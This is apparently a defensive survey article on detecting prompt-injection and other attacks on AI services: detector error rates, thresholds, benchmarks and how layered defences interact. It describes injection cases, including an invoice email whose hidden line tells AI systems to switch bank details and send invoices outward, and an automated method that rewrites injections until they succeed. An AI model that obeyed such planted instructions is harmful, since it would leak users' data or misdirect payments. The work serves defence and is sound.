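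Another option is to run a second detector on whatever the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones remain each day. In practice, some of their mistakes would overlap, so the improvement would be smaller.

Showing that a detector meets such a low false-positive rate also takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, the operator can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. The operator therefore needs about 31,500 harmless examples with no false alarms to show that the rate is below one in 10,500. The *BrowseSafe++* test set has 9,175 clean pages, which is too few to show this even for a perfect detector, and the rate could be higher on the service's own traffic.

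### Triage and confirmation

When an attacker breaks into an ordinary computer, the attack often leaves a trace that an analyst can check, such as a crashed program or a file that matches known malware. A successful attack on a model may leave no such trace. For example, a spam filter that has been deceived returns "legitimate" in its usual format, and only someone who knows the right answer can tell that it is wrong.

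The analyst also has to rule out innocent explanations. In July 2022, a commercial phishing detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to examine by hand. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied these samples in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and found that the vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. The 100 altered phishing pages mentioned earlier came from the same detector.

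Mistakes by the service's own engineers can look like attacks too. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, describes one whose malware model got worse after retraining. It looked like poisoning, but an investigation of the data showed that a badly configured filter had let one common family of malware dominate the training data.

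An analyst who confirms that a message contains an injection still doesn't know whether the injection worked. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that some models recognise an injection when asked to look for one but still follow it when carrying out a task. Models also sometimes ignore an instruction that the detector flagged. The analyst therefore has to compare the assistant's actions with the user's request, which is possible only if the service logged both.

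Grouping alerts can save much of this work. Khodayari and colleagues grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position in the page, so that a reviewer could judge a whole group at once. This helped because people copy injections from one another, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed cases. A new attack written for one company would not fit any existing group, so an analyst would have to judge it separately.

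Engineers can use confirmed incidents to adjust the detector, but few services have many. Suppose the email company has 20 confirmed injections and its detector catches 19. The measured detection rate is 95%, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. The examples are also biased, because most were found because a detector flagged them. To find the attacks the detector missed, the company would have to read unflagged requests. In the example above, five attacks a day are among about 990,000 unflagged requests, so an analyst would read about 200,000 of them, on average, to find one.

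### Deciding how to respond

The right threshold depends partly on what the company does with an alert. If each alert takes $5 of an analyst's time, the company spends about $530 for each real attack it finds. That may be worthwhile if the attacks would have stolen whole mailboxes, but not if most of them would have failed anyway. Automatic blocking needs no analyst, but it would stop almost 10,000 harmless requests a day. A false alarm matters much less if the assistant only asks the user to confirm before forwarding mail, so the company can set a lower threshold for that response.

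*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers the same problem for ordinary computer networks. It argues that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. The email company might, for example, investigate an account only after it had set off several alerts. Waiting makes sense against someone copying a model, who has to send many queries, but it's a poor choice against an injected email, which can do its damage before a second alert.

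Once the team has confirmed an attack, it has to work out what else the attacker affected and contain the damage. With ransomware, analysts look for other infected machines and disconnect them. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues pointed out that this is harder when several other systems depend on a model, since switching it off may break them. Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay after attackers poisoned it in 2016. A company may not be able to suspend a spam filter, however, and it may have no way to switch off a model that runs on customers' own devices. Engineers also have no standard way to check that a repaired model resists the attack and still works as well as before.

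### How often attacks happen

The base rate of 100 in a million was invented, and measured base rates are hard to find. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in roughly half of a web crawl from October 2025, or about eight pages in a million. The pages came from only 285 hosts. Site operators had written 81% of the injections, and many were meant to protect content or expose automated visitors, so people may disagree about whether they count as attacks. When the researchers tested injections on 13 models, the models complied in at most 8% of trials, and in about 1% or fewer when the page kept its structure.

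Eight in a million is probably too low for some services and too high for others. A search for known phrases misses injections worded differently. An attacker can also send mail straight to the email service's users, so the share of hostile messages could be much higher there than on the open web. *BrowseSafe++* reports how many pages the filters selected but not how many the agent read in total, so it does not help estimate this share.

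For other kinds of attack, most of the evidence comes from asking practitioners. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of the 139 participants (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. Their descriptions reduce that number considerably:

| What the participant described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
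| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| No usable description | 9 |

Only five participants, or 3.6%, described an attack on machine learning. Two of the evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. One of the poisoning cases involved insiders, so a detector that looks for outsiders with suspicious accounts would not have helped. Employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

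Public databases contain even less. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. Some published cases are not really attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice.

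These low counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a survey or database can include only attacks that someone noticed. Victims are especially unlikely to report extraction and membership inference. The copying campaigns against Anthropic became public because the company had looked for them.

### How prepared organisations are

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, and their study is still the usual reference for how prepared companies are for attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 organisations that answered clearly, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The figure is given as 25 of 28 in the paper's introduction, and Microsoft repeated that version in its 2020 announcement of a catalogue of attack techniques. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of these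 attacks, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst, more worried about targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Twenty-two of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, so companies elsewhere may have been even less prepared.

Grosse and colleagues found in 2022 that organisations had more protective measures if they had already experienced a circumvention or expected to become a target. Experience may prompt organisations to invest in security, but those that monitor their systems more closely may also notice more attacks. Either way, an organisation that cannot detect attacks has little evidence to justify spending money on detecting them.

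*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, of 271 practitioners, which asked how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread evenly around 50, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. Participants may have had no basis for an estimate.

The survey was more informative about what outsiders can reach, which affects what an operator needs to monitor. About 48% of participants said outsiders could not query their model. The rest usually either set a limit below 100 queries or had no limit, while many published evasion and model-copying attacks need between 100 and 100,000. A service without limits needs a detector that looks for long sequences of queries from one account, but a service with a limit of 50 may have little use for one. Only 6.6% said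 their training data was publicly accessible, but almost half fine-tuned models from other companies, and those models may already contain a backdoor. More than a third needed results in real time, which rules out slow detectors unless they run after the answer is sent.

All these surveys predate the widespread use of agents that read mail and call tools. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) still drew on Microsoft's 28 interviews to design its own study of industry professionals. Companies have had strong reasons to improve since 2020, but we cannot tell from the older figures whether they have.

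### What real attackers do

Much of the research on evasion assumes that attackers calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would shift the model's answer. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely need gradients. They think researchers study attacks on isolated models, while attackers face whole systems and choose the easiest method that works.

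Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers. The early layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The detector's response is delayed and draws on several layers, so a spammer may not learn which attempt triggered it, or even that a model was involved. This makes it hard to carry out an attack that adjusts each query according to the previous answer.

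They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often judge an attack by how many queries it needs, but a criminal might well prefer one that needs more queries but less time. Among 88 relevant papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

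The claim that attackers do not use gradients warrants caution. The phishing samples came from cases where the detector was uncertain, whereas a well-made adversarial example would make the detector confidently wrong and so would not appear in the samples. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it adds little independent support.

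Apruzzese and colleagues say that defences which stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. If they are broadly right, an operator should judge a detector partly by how well it handles crude attacks. The repeated templates found on the web also suggest that crude attacks are common, although the search looked for stock phrases and so was likely to find attacks of this kind. A filter that is cheap to run and raises very few false alarms could remove many of them and leave analysts more time for unusual cases.

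However, crude attacks may not stay common if better ones become easy to make. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a program that tries an injection on an agent, uses a language model to work out why it failed, and rewrites it. The original injections, most of them collected from real websites, succeeded on a few percent of tasks. The rewritten versions succeeded 79% of the time on average, and up to 95% against some agents. The program needed feedback from the agent but no gradients, so an attacker could refine injections the same way on a copy of the assistant.

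Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples, meaning methods for working out afterwards how an attacker made a suspicious input. This research would need the exact inputs that deceived real services, and a service that deletes everything it did not flag will have discarded the most useful ones.

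## Why a detector fitted to one service fails on another

Few services have enough confirmed attacks to train their own detector, so most have to use one that somebody else trained on other data. That detector's published error rates may not hold for their traffic.

One cause is that a detector learns whatever separates the attacks in its training data from the harmless examples, whether or not it has to do with attacking. Suppose engineers train an injection detector on harmless questions that people typed into a chatbot and on attacks that all arrived by email. The detector can get nearly every example right by learning to recognise an email. If it does, it will flag ordinary mail when an email service installs it.

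The threshold can also be wrong for the new service, even if the detector learned something useful. An operator may have set it so that 1% of the harmless inputs to one service score above it. Another service's harmless inputs may score higher, perhaps because they contain more commands, and then more than 1% of them will exceed the threshold.

### Testing on an unfamiliar dataset

Researchers usually test a detector on examples held back from training, but those examples often come from the same collections as the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates a detector's scores. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 examples of harmless text, prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests. Most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector could predict the label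 of most datasets' examples by identifying which dataset they came from.

The detectors were probes, which read a language model's activations. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher divides all the examples into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been tested on. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. For three other models, it fell by between 0.08 and 0.17.

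Results for individual datasets vary widely around the average. With the threshold at 0.5, a probe trained without the Enron collection of business emails flagged 17.4% of them, although all were harmless. A probe trained with other Enron emails flagged 0.8%. A probe trained without Dolly, a collection of everyday questions and instructions, flagged only 0.4% of it. A platform that tested its detector only on questions like Dolly's would not find out how often it would flag harmless messages on an email service.

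Fomin also tested whether the probes relied on signs of where a text came from. A separate classifier could name the source dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Fomin then retrained the probe without each dataset in turn and recorded how the weight of each feature changed:

retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

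Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0. If the weight stays near 2.0 whichever dataset Fomin leaves out, the feature's retention is near 1. If the weight drops to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, the feature's retention is 0.03, and its usefulness depended mostly on that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. The count depends on the chosen cutoff, and is 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

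Removing the 14 features hardly changed the AUC, apparently because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that the 14 caused the gap. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of some kind of attack.

Seven standard techniques for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data did not close the gap. In one of them, Fomin removed the activation patterns that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on a collection of injected emails but fell by 34 on a collection of injected tool results. This suggests that the signs of an attack partly overlap with the signs of a text's source inside the model, so removing signs of the source can also remove signs of an attack.

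Other detectors have shown similar weaknesses. *GuardNet* (2026) describes an early version of an injection detector that did well on familiar data but had an F1 of 0.46 on a dataset it had not seen. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models struggled with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, both of which an assistant that summarises email threads would encounter.

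### Moving a threshold

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, kept three released injection detectors unchanged and moved their thresholds to new data. They were ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each one, Biswas chose a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset, then applied it to harmless text from three other sources:

| Detector | Original prompts | Emails and tables | Prompts from a jailbreak dataset | Prompts containing words common in attacks |
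|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.0% | 39.7% | 1.3% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 1.0% | 14.5% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 1.0% | 2.7% | 19.6% | 13.0% |

The best detector for one kind of traffic can be the worst for another. The smallest detector flagged the fewest emails and tables but the most prompts from the jailbreak dataset, so an operator cannot choose between detectors from a single test.

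The detectors also missed between 53% and 84% of the attacks in the original dataset. They missed between 69% and 97% of the instructions that Biswas placed in emails and tables to change the assistant's behaviour without using harmful wording, for example by making it answer in another language. ProtectAI v2 gave such instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone but only 0.07 inside a document. The detector seems to respond to how a text reads as a whole, so it works poorly when only one line of an ordinary email is hostile.

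Operators might hope to notice a badly placed threshold by checking the detector's calibration. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the inputs that score 0.8 really are attacks. The usual measure sorts the inputs into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of attacks there:

calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of inputs in the bin) × |average score − share of attacks|

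The larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of only 0.062 on a set of 838 documents, 60 of which contained injected scams or misinformation. A detector that scored every document zero would never raise an alert, yet its error would be only 60/838, or 0.072. Biswas found that Prompt Guard's error on the 60 attacks alone was 0.907. A low overall calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, especially where attacks are rare.

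Biswas also emphasises that the detectors confidently missed attacks, scoring them close to zero. Low scores were partly inevitable, because the thresholds were all below 0.03 and any missed attack has to score below the threshold. But the missed attacks averaged 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds, so sending borderline cases to an analyst would not have caught many of them. The study has a single author and one source of injected documents. The texts were also very short, with a median of 19 tokens, so the results may differ for full-length emails.

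### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Some services receive a lot of harmless text that looks hostile. Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors on such text in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained three themselves and used the other four, two injection detectors and two general safety classifiers, as released.

Their harmless test prompts included 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, which they selected because the prompts discussed security, system prompts or similar topics. Another 600 were specially written to resemble injections. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 prompts and disagreed about whether a prompt was harmless only once. The detectors that Shire and Kim had trained gave these results, averaged over five training runs with the threshold at 0.5:

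| Detector | F1 on familiar data | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Public security-related prompts flagged | Specially written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT, a smaller fine-tuned model | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Model based on word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

The figures show that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 can fail badly on one kind of harmless request, and that the F1 does not reveal this failure. They do not estimate how often the detectors would block harmless requests in a real service, because Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms.

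The researchers then tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and flagged no more than 10% of the public security-related prompts. No threshold met both targets for any of the three detectors. When the F1 target was met, the lowest average false-positive rates on these prompts were 23% for DeBERTa, 28% for DistilBERT and 24% for the word-frequency model.

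The word-frequency model is simple enough to inspect. The security-related terms that raised its score most included "disregard", "hidden", "system" and "instructions", which are also common in legitimate discussions of security. The model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attack. The neural detectors may have learned similar associations, but Shire and Kim did not test this directly.

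A service's subject can affect how well a detector works even when nobody mentions security. The word-frequency model flagged 25% of harmless legal texts but no harmless medical ones. DistilBERT caught over 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial text but only 44% of those in text about computer code.

Format matters too, particularly for agents that read the output of other software. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but it flags 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench, two sets of simulated tasks for agents. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one was a password confirmation. An agent often reads several outputs in one task, so blocking the flagged outputs in AgentDojo would stop 69.1% of tasks.

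Several other detectors in the same test, including Prompt Guard 2, flagged fewer than 1% of outputs in both sets, and detectors that raised many false alarms in one set tended to do so in the other. A test on one agent may therefore be a fair guide to false alarms on another, although tests on web pages and emails were not. However, detectors that raise fewer false alarms may also miss more attacks. Shire and Kim tested two general safety classifiers, which flagged fewer of the harmless security-related prompts than Shire and Kim's own detectors did but caught fewer than half of the ordinary injections.

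### One detector, two assistants

Suppose two companies install the DeBERTa detector with its threshold at 0.5. One runs a cooking assistant. The other runs an assistant for its security team, and 60% of that team's harmless requests quote or discuss attacks. Each assistant receives 10,000 harmless requests a day. For illustration, assume that the detector flags 1.2% of ordinary requests and 31.4% of security-related ones, as in Shire and Kim's tests. If s is the security-related share of the harmless requests, then

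false-positive rate = 1.2% × (1 − s) + 31.4% × s

For the cooking assistant, s is 0 and the detector raises 120 false alarms a day. For the security team, the false-alarm rate is 19.3%, or about 1,930 a day. The cooking company might accept this detector, at least for a mild response such as asking the user to confirm an action, but the security team would probably switch it off.

Raising the threshold would not help the security team much. In one of Shire and Kim's training runs, DeBERTa scored 32% of the harmless test prompts at 0.9 or higher and 63% at 0.1 or lower. Only about 5% lay in between, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 could prevent false alarms on at most that share of the harmless prompts.

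The two companies also want different verdicts on the same text. If a recipe page contains an instruction to forward the user's mailbox, the cooking company wants the detector to block the page. A security analyst may paste that page into the other assistant to ask what the attacker was trying to do, and blocking it would prevent the assistant from answering. A detector that receives only the page has to give it the same score in both places. More training cannot fix this, because nothing in the page distinguishes the two cases.

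### Local thresholds and local examples

The easiest remedy is to choose the threshold on the service's own harmless traffic. This gives the operator the intended false-positive rate as long as the traffic stays the same, but the detector may then catch very few attacks. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of harmless emails and tables, ProtectAI v2 missed at least 98% of the injected instructions. The larger Prompt Guard missed 68% of the scams and misinformation. It also missed 96% of the instructions without harmful language, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed all of those instructions.

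These detectors failed because their scores did not separate injected documents from clean ones. On the instructions without harmful language, their AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.62, and ProtectAI v2, which had the lowest AUC, tended to score the injected documents below the clean ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a similar failure by LLM Guard, another released detector. On a test of distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts with similar language, it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate.

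Some apparent gains from local thresholds are misleading. In Fomin's tests, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 by 17 percentage points on one collection of documents, but attacks made up 95% of that collection, unlike the traffic of any real service. A detector that flagged every document in it would have an F1 of 0.98.

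*Gate AI* (2026) proposes a more useful check. The operator chooses a false-positive rate and finds the threshold that produces it on each data source. If these thresholds are far apart, a single threshold will work badly on some sources. A platform could run this check on samples from several services before setting a default threshold.

Rescaling the scores is another form of calibration, and it does not address the problem. The usual method divides the detector's raw output, z, by a constant T before converting it to a score between 0 and 1:

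score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Shire and Kim found that a temperature T of about 2 was best for DeBERTa. This setting turns a score of 0.95 into about 0.81, and it roughly halved the calibration error on familiar data. But every score stays on the same side of 0.5, so the detector flagged exactly the same prompts. Rescaling also leaves the inputs in the same order, so any result from a new threshold on the rescaled scores was already possible with some threshold on the original ones.

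Training on examples from the service itself looks more promising. On two of Fomin's datasets that contained both attacks and harmless text, accuracy was 18 and 25 percentage points higher when the training data included other examples from the same dataset. On two others, the gain was under 3 points. Accuracy also improved on the Enron emails, but those were all harmless, so the probe may have learned that anything resembling Enron mail is safe, and it might then miss an attack written in the same style. To avoid this, an operator needs both harmless traffic and attacks from its own service, but most operators have very few such attacks.

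### Adding harmless examples that look hostile

Engineers can also train a detector to recognise that alarming words are often harmless. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes an earlier detector, InjecGuard, whose designers generated harmless training examples containing words it had wrongly associated with attacks. They also published NotInject, a test of 339 harmless prompts containing such words, which Biswas used for the last column of the table above.

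Some detectors now do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one such word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite, another safety model, flagged 1.8% and 10.6% respectively. These rates are much lower than those Biswas measured for older detectors at very low thresholds.

Success on a test of this kind may not carry over to real requests. Shire and Kim added 419 specially written harmless examples to their training data and retrained their two neural detectors. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the specially written test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. DistilBERT's rate on the public prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, a change that could have been due to chance. Using between 100 and 419 extra examples made no consistent difference.

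The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the style of the added examples, a different form of the weakness Fomin found. Shire and Kim did not try adding harmless examples that resembled the public prompts. To do that, a security team would need to collect past requests to its own service, check that they are harmless and train the detector on them. This may well work better, but it would be another adjustment for one service.

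### Context and larger judges

Another remedy is to give the detector more context, such as the rest of the conversation, which may reduce false alarms. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak detectors, reports that those designed to consider a whole session generally had low false-positive rates, while the rates of those that examined one piece of text varied widely. The detectors also differed in other ways, so context may not explain the difference.

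A detector can also use what the model does with the text as context. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a system that filters retrieved documents and then checks the model's response. The second check can correct some of the filter's mistakes, but the system still flagged 5.7% of harmless documents. Most of its false alarms came from text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands.

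A language model acting as a judge may also recognise attacks better than a small classifier. Biswas tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on the same injected documents on which the small classifiers had failed. Its AUC on instructions without harmful language was 0.91, but with a threshold chosen on the original prompts, it missed 80% of these instructions and flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents. A lower threshold would catch more attacks while still flagging no more than the intended 1% of clean documents, so local calibration should help, but Biswas reset thresholds only for the three small classifiers and did not measure the gain.

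*PromptSleuth* (2025) also reports good results for a judge. PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find injections, was the most stable of eight existing defences and missed 12% of attacks. But a judge can raise more false alarms than its operator intended. Biswas's judge, with its threshold set to flag 1% of the original harmless prompts, flagged 8.8% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak dataset.

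The judge's own instructions are another thing to adjust. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four different prompts and tested each on the same mixture of indirect injections and harmless text:

| Prompt given to the judge | Injections caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Request that mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Request with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
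| Request to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The security-analyst prompt caught the most injections by far, but it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one of the datasets. Fomin's and Biswas's judges are both small by current standards, and a larger model may be less sensitive to wording. Operators would still have to test the prompt on their own traffic, because an average over several datasets can hide a failure on the one most like their service.

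## Why mitigations are fitted to each service

Even if a detector worked equally well everywhere, the right response to an attack would still depend on what the service can do. Suppose an attacker breaks into a supplier's mail account and sends the supplier's customers an otherwise ordinary invoice containing a line that email programs do not display. In that line, the attacker instructs any AI system handling the invoice to use new bank details and to send copies of the past year's invoices to an outside address.

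Three services at one of these customers might read the email: a summariser that only writes plain text for employees, an assistant that can also send mail, and an agent that pays suppliers on its own. All three could run on the same model, and the line could deceive the model in each.

| Service | Harm | Control that stops it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | An employee may copy the attacker's bank details from the summary | Show where in the email each payment detail appears, so the employee can check it | The employee reads the email instead of the summary |
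| Assistant that sends mail | The attacker receives a year of invoices | Ask the user before sending anything to a new outside address | The user stops to approve a legitimate message |
| Agent that pays suppliers | The company pays the attacker | Pay only accounts in a register that the agent cannot change | The supplier waits while an employee phones to check |

These controls are not interchangeable. The summariser sends nothing, so asking the user to approve outgoing mail would not protect it. A register of bank accounts does not stop the assistant from leaking invoices, and an agent that works overnight may have no user available to approve its actions.

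The services also need different thresholds. Let p be the chance that a flagged email is an attack, H the average harm from letting an attack through, and C the cost of stopping a harmless email. Stopping the email costs less on average than letting it through if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (H + C). With invented costs, this gives:

| Service | H | C | Stop the email if p is above |
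|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | $20 | $1 | 4.8% |
| Assistant that sends mail | $5,000 | $2 | 0.04% |
| Agent that pays suppliers | $30,000 | $60 | 0.2% |

An email with a 0.1% chance of being an attack is worth stopping for the assistant but not for the other two services. The agent can do the most harm, but its false alarms also do the most damage.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against multiplying harm by likelihood in this way for very large systems. Something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a service with users worldwide. Microsoft recommends prioritising harms by severity and using likelihood to choose the response. The company with the payment agent might therefore require a phone call for every change of bank details, whatever the detector's score.

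The same guidance tells teams to start with what they need to protect and to decide which actions the system must never take. A model provider cannot decide this for a customer whose business it does not know. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* therefore recommends different controls for different applications. For example, an agent with tools should have narrow permissions and ask for confirmation before risky actions, while a system that supports important decisions should show how uncertain its answers are. Microsoft lists delays, extra development work and time spent on approvals among the drawbacks, but gives no measurements of how well the controls work.

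The flow of data matters as much as the permissions. An assistant that can send mail is less exposed if it reads only documents written by the company's own staff. If a developer later connects it to incoming mail, outsiders can send it text. If the developer also connects it to the company's shared files, those outsiders have more to steal. The developer then has to reconsider the controls, although the model has not changed.

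### Defences trained into the model

Some defences change how the model treats untrusted text. StruQ and SecAlign use reserved markers to separate instructions from data and train the model to ignore instructions in the data. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to give priority to the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last to text from tools.

A company that rents a model through another firm's interface usually cannot add such a defence itself. Zhou and colleagues classify eight of the defences they reviewed as ways to harden the model, and of these only Jatmo does not depend on the party that trains the model. In Jatmo, a developer takes a base model that has never learned to follow instructions in general and trains it for a single task. The resulting model is unlikely to follow an injected instruction. This could suit the invoice summariser, but not an assistant, which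 has to follow whatever instructions its user gives.

A provider can train a defence into a model once for all its customers, so this cause makes defences differ more between models than between services. But the provider has to repeat the work for each new model, and customers can undo some of it. Zhou and colleagues cite tests in which even harmless further training made a model less safe. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own invoices therefore cannot assume that the provider's published test results still apply.

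### When defences interfere

Most services need several defences, and one can weaken another. In *Landseer* (2026), Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues tested this with a system that runs defences together and measures the results. Of the 35 techniques they surveyed, 11 had no public code, four were for tables of data instead of images, and six had bugs they could not fix. They got 11 of the remaining 14 to work in their system and tested about 700 combinations on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

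A pair of defences counted as conflicting if any measure of performance worsened by more than 2%. Eight of the 15 pairs compared with earlier research conflicted. Five of the eight paired adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples, with watermarking, backdoor removal, differential privacy, fingerprinting (which identifies a stolen copy from the way it classifies inputs) or a tool for explaining the model's answers.

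Watermarking also conflicted with backdoor removal. To watermark a classifier, its owner can train it to give a secret response to a secret trigger, and later test a suspected copy for that response. This watermark is itself a backdoor, so a tool that removes backdoors is likely to damage it. An operator who wants both to prove ownership and to clean the model may have to accept a weaker watermark or less thorough backdoor removal.

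The stage at which engineers apply a defence can decide whether it conflicts with another:

| Goals to combine | Combination that conflicted | Combination that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Resist evasion and poisoning | Adversarial training, then backdoor removal | Outlier removal from the data, then adversarial training |
| Resist evasion and identify copies | Adversarial training and fingerprinting | A robustness defence added after training, and fingerprinting |
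| Watermark the model and resist poisoning | Watermarking, then backdoor removal | Watermarking and outlier removal, both before training |

Outlier removal followed by adversarial training improved both measures by more than 5%.

Sometimes the order of two defences within a stage also mattered. Removing outliers before adding a watermark generally gave better results than the reverse, but only if the operator also used adversarial training or backdoor removal. The order made no difference when the two defences were used alone, so the outlier filter deleting the odd examples that carry the watermark would not fully explain the effect. An operator could therefore test the pair, find no problem, and create one by adding a third defence.

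Sharma and colleagues found that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in over 95% of combinations. They count improvements as interference, so the figure includes cases where one defence strengthened another. Some of the changes may also be noise. For example, adding a fingerprinting tool to a group of five other defences improved resistance to evasion, although fingerprinting only analyses the finished model.

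Conflicts between defences are hard to predict without testing. An earlier method predicted that adversarial training and later backdoor removal would work together, but its designers found a conflict when they tested the pair, and so did Sharma and colleagues. For three other pairs, Sharma and colleagues' results contradicted earlier conclusions, perhaps because the researchers had used different techniques, models or data. A platform could publish a list of compatible defences, but a service with a different model would have reason to retest them.

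All these experiments used one small classifier, and none involved prompt injection. There is even less evidence about language-model services. None of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed tested how defences at different layers of a service combine, but they cite work showing that such combinations can fail. For example, differential privacy may protect a model's training data when the model is used alone, but adding a filter to the model's output can still reveal whether a record was in that data.

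### Who controls each layer

Zhou and colleagues divide a language-model service into five layers. When a customer uses a public interface, the provider controls the first three: the model and its training, the software that runs it, and the interface that checks accounts, limits use and bills customers. The developer controls the fourth layer, where the application combines the system prompt, the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results into one input. The fifth layer is the output, including any actions that tools carry out.

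Of the 50 defences in the review, 30 depend on the provider. Customers could deploy the other 20 themselves, including filters on the input, limits on an agent's tools and ways to remove sensitive words from a prompt.

Customers can do little about the provider's layers, as prompt caching shows. To save computation, a provider may store its work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. If customers share this store, one may be able to learn about another's prompts from small differences in response time. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit from late 2024 that detected caching at 8 of 17 commercial providers, 7 of which shared the cache between customers. Only the provider can give each customer a separate cache, and doing so loses much of the saving in computation.

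Who controls each layer also depends on how the customer gets the model. A bank that runs a private copy may control or audit all the layers, while a start-up that buys access through a reseller may not be able to verify which model it is using. Two services that use the same model for the same purpose can therefore have different defences available.

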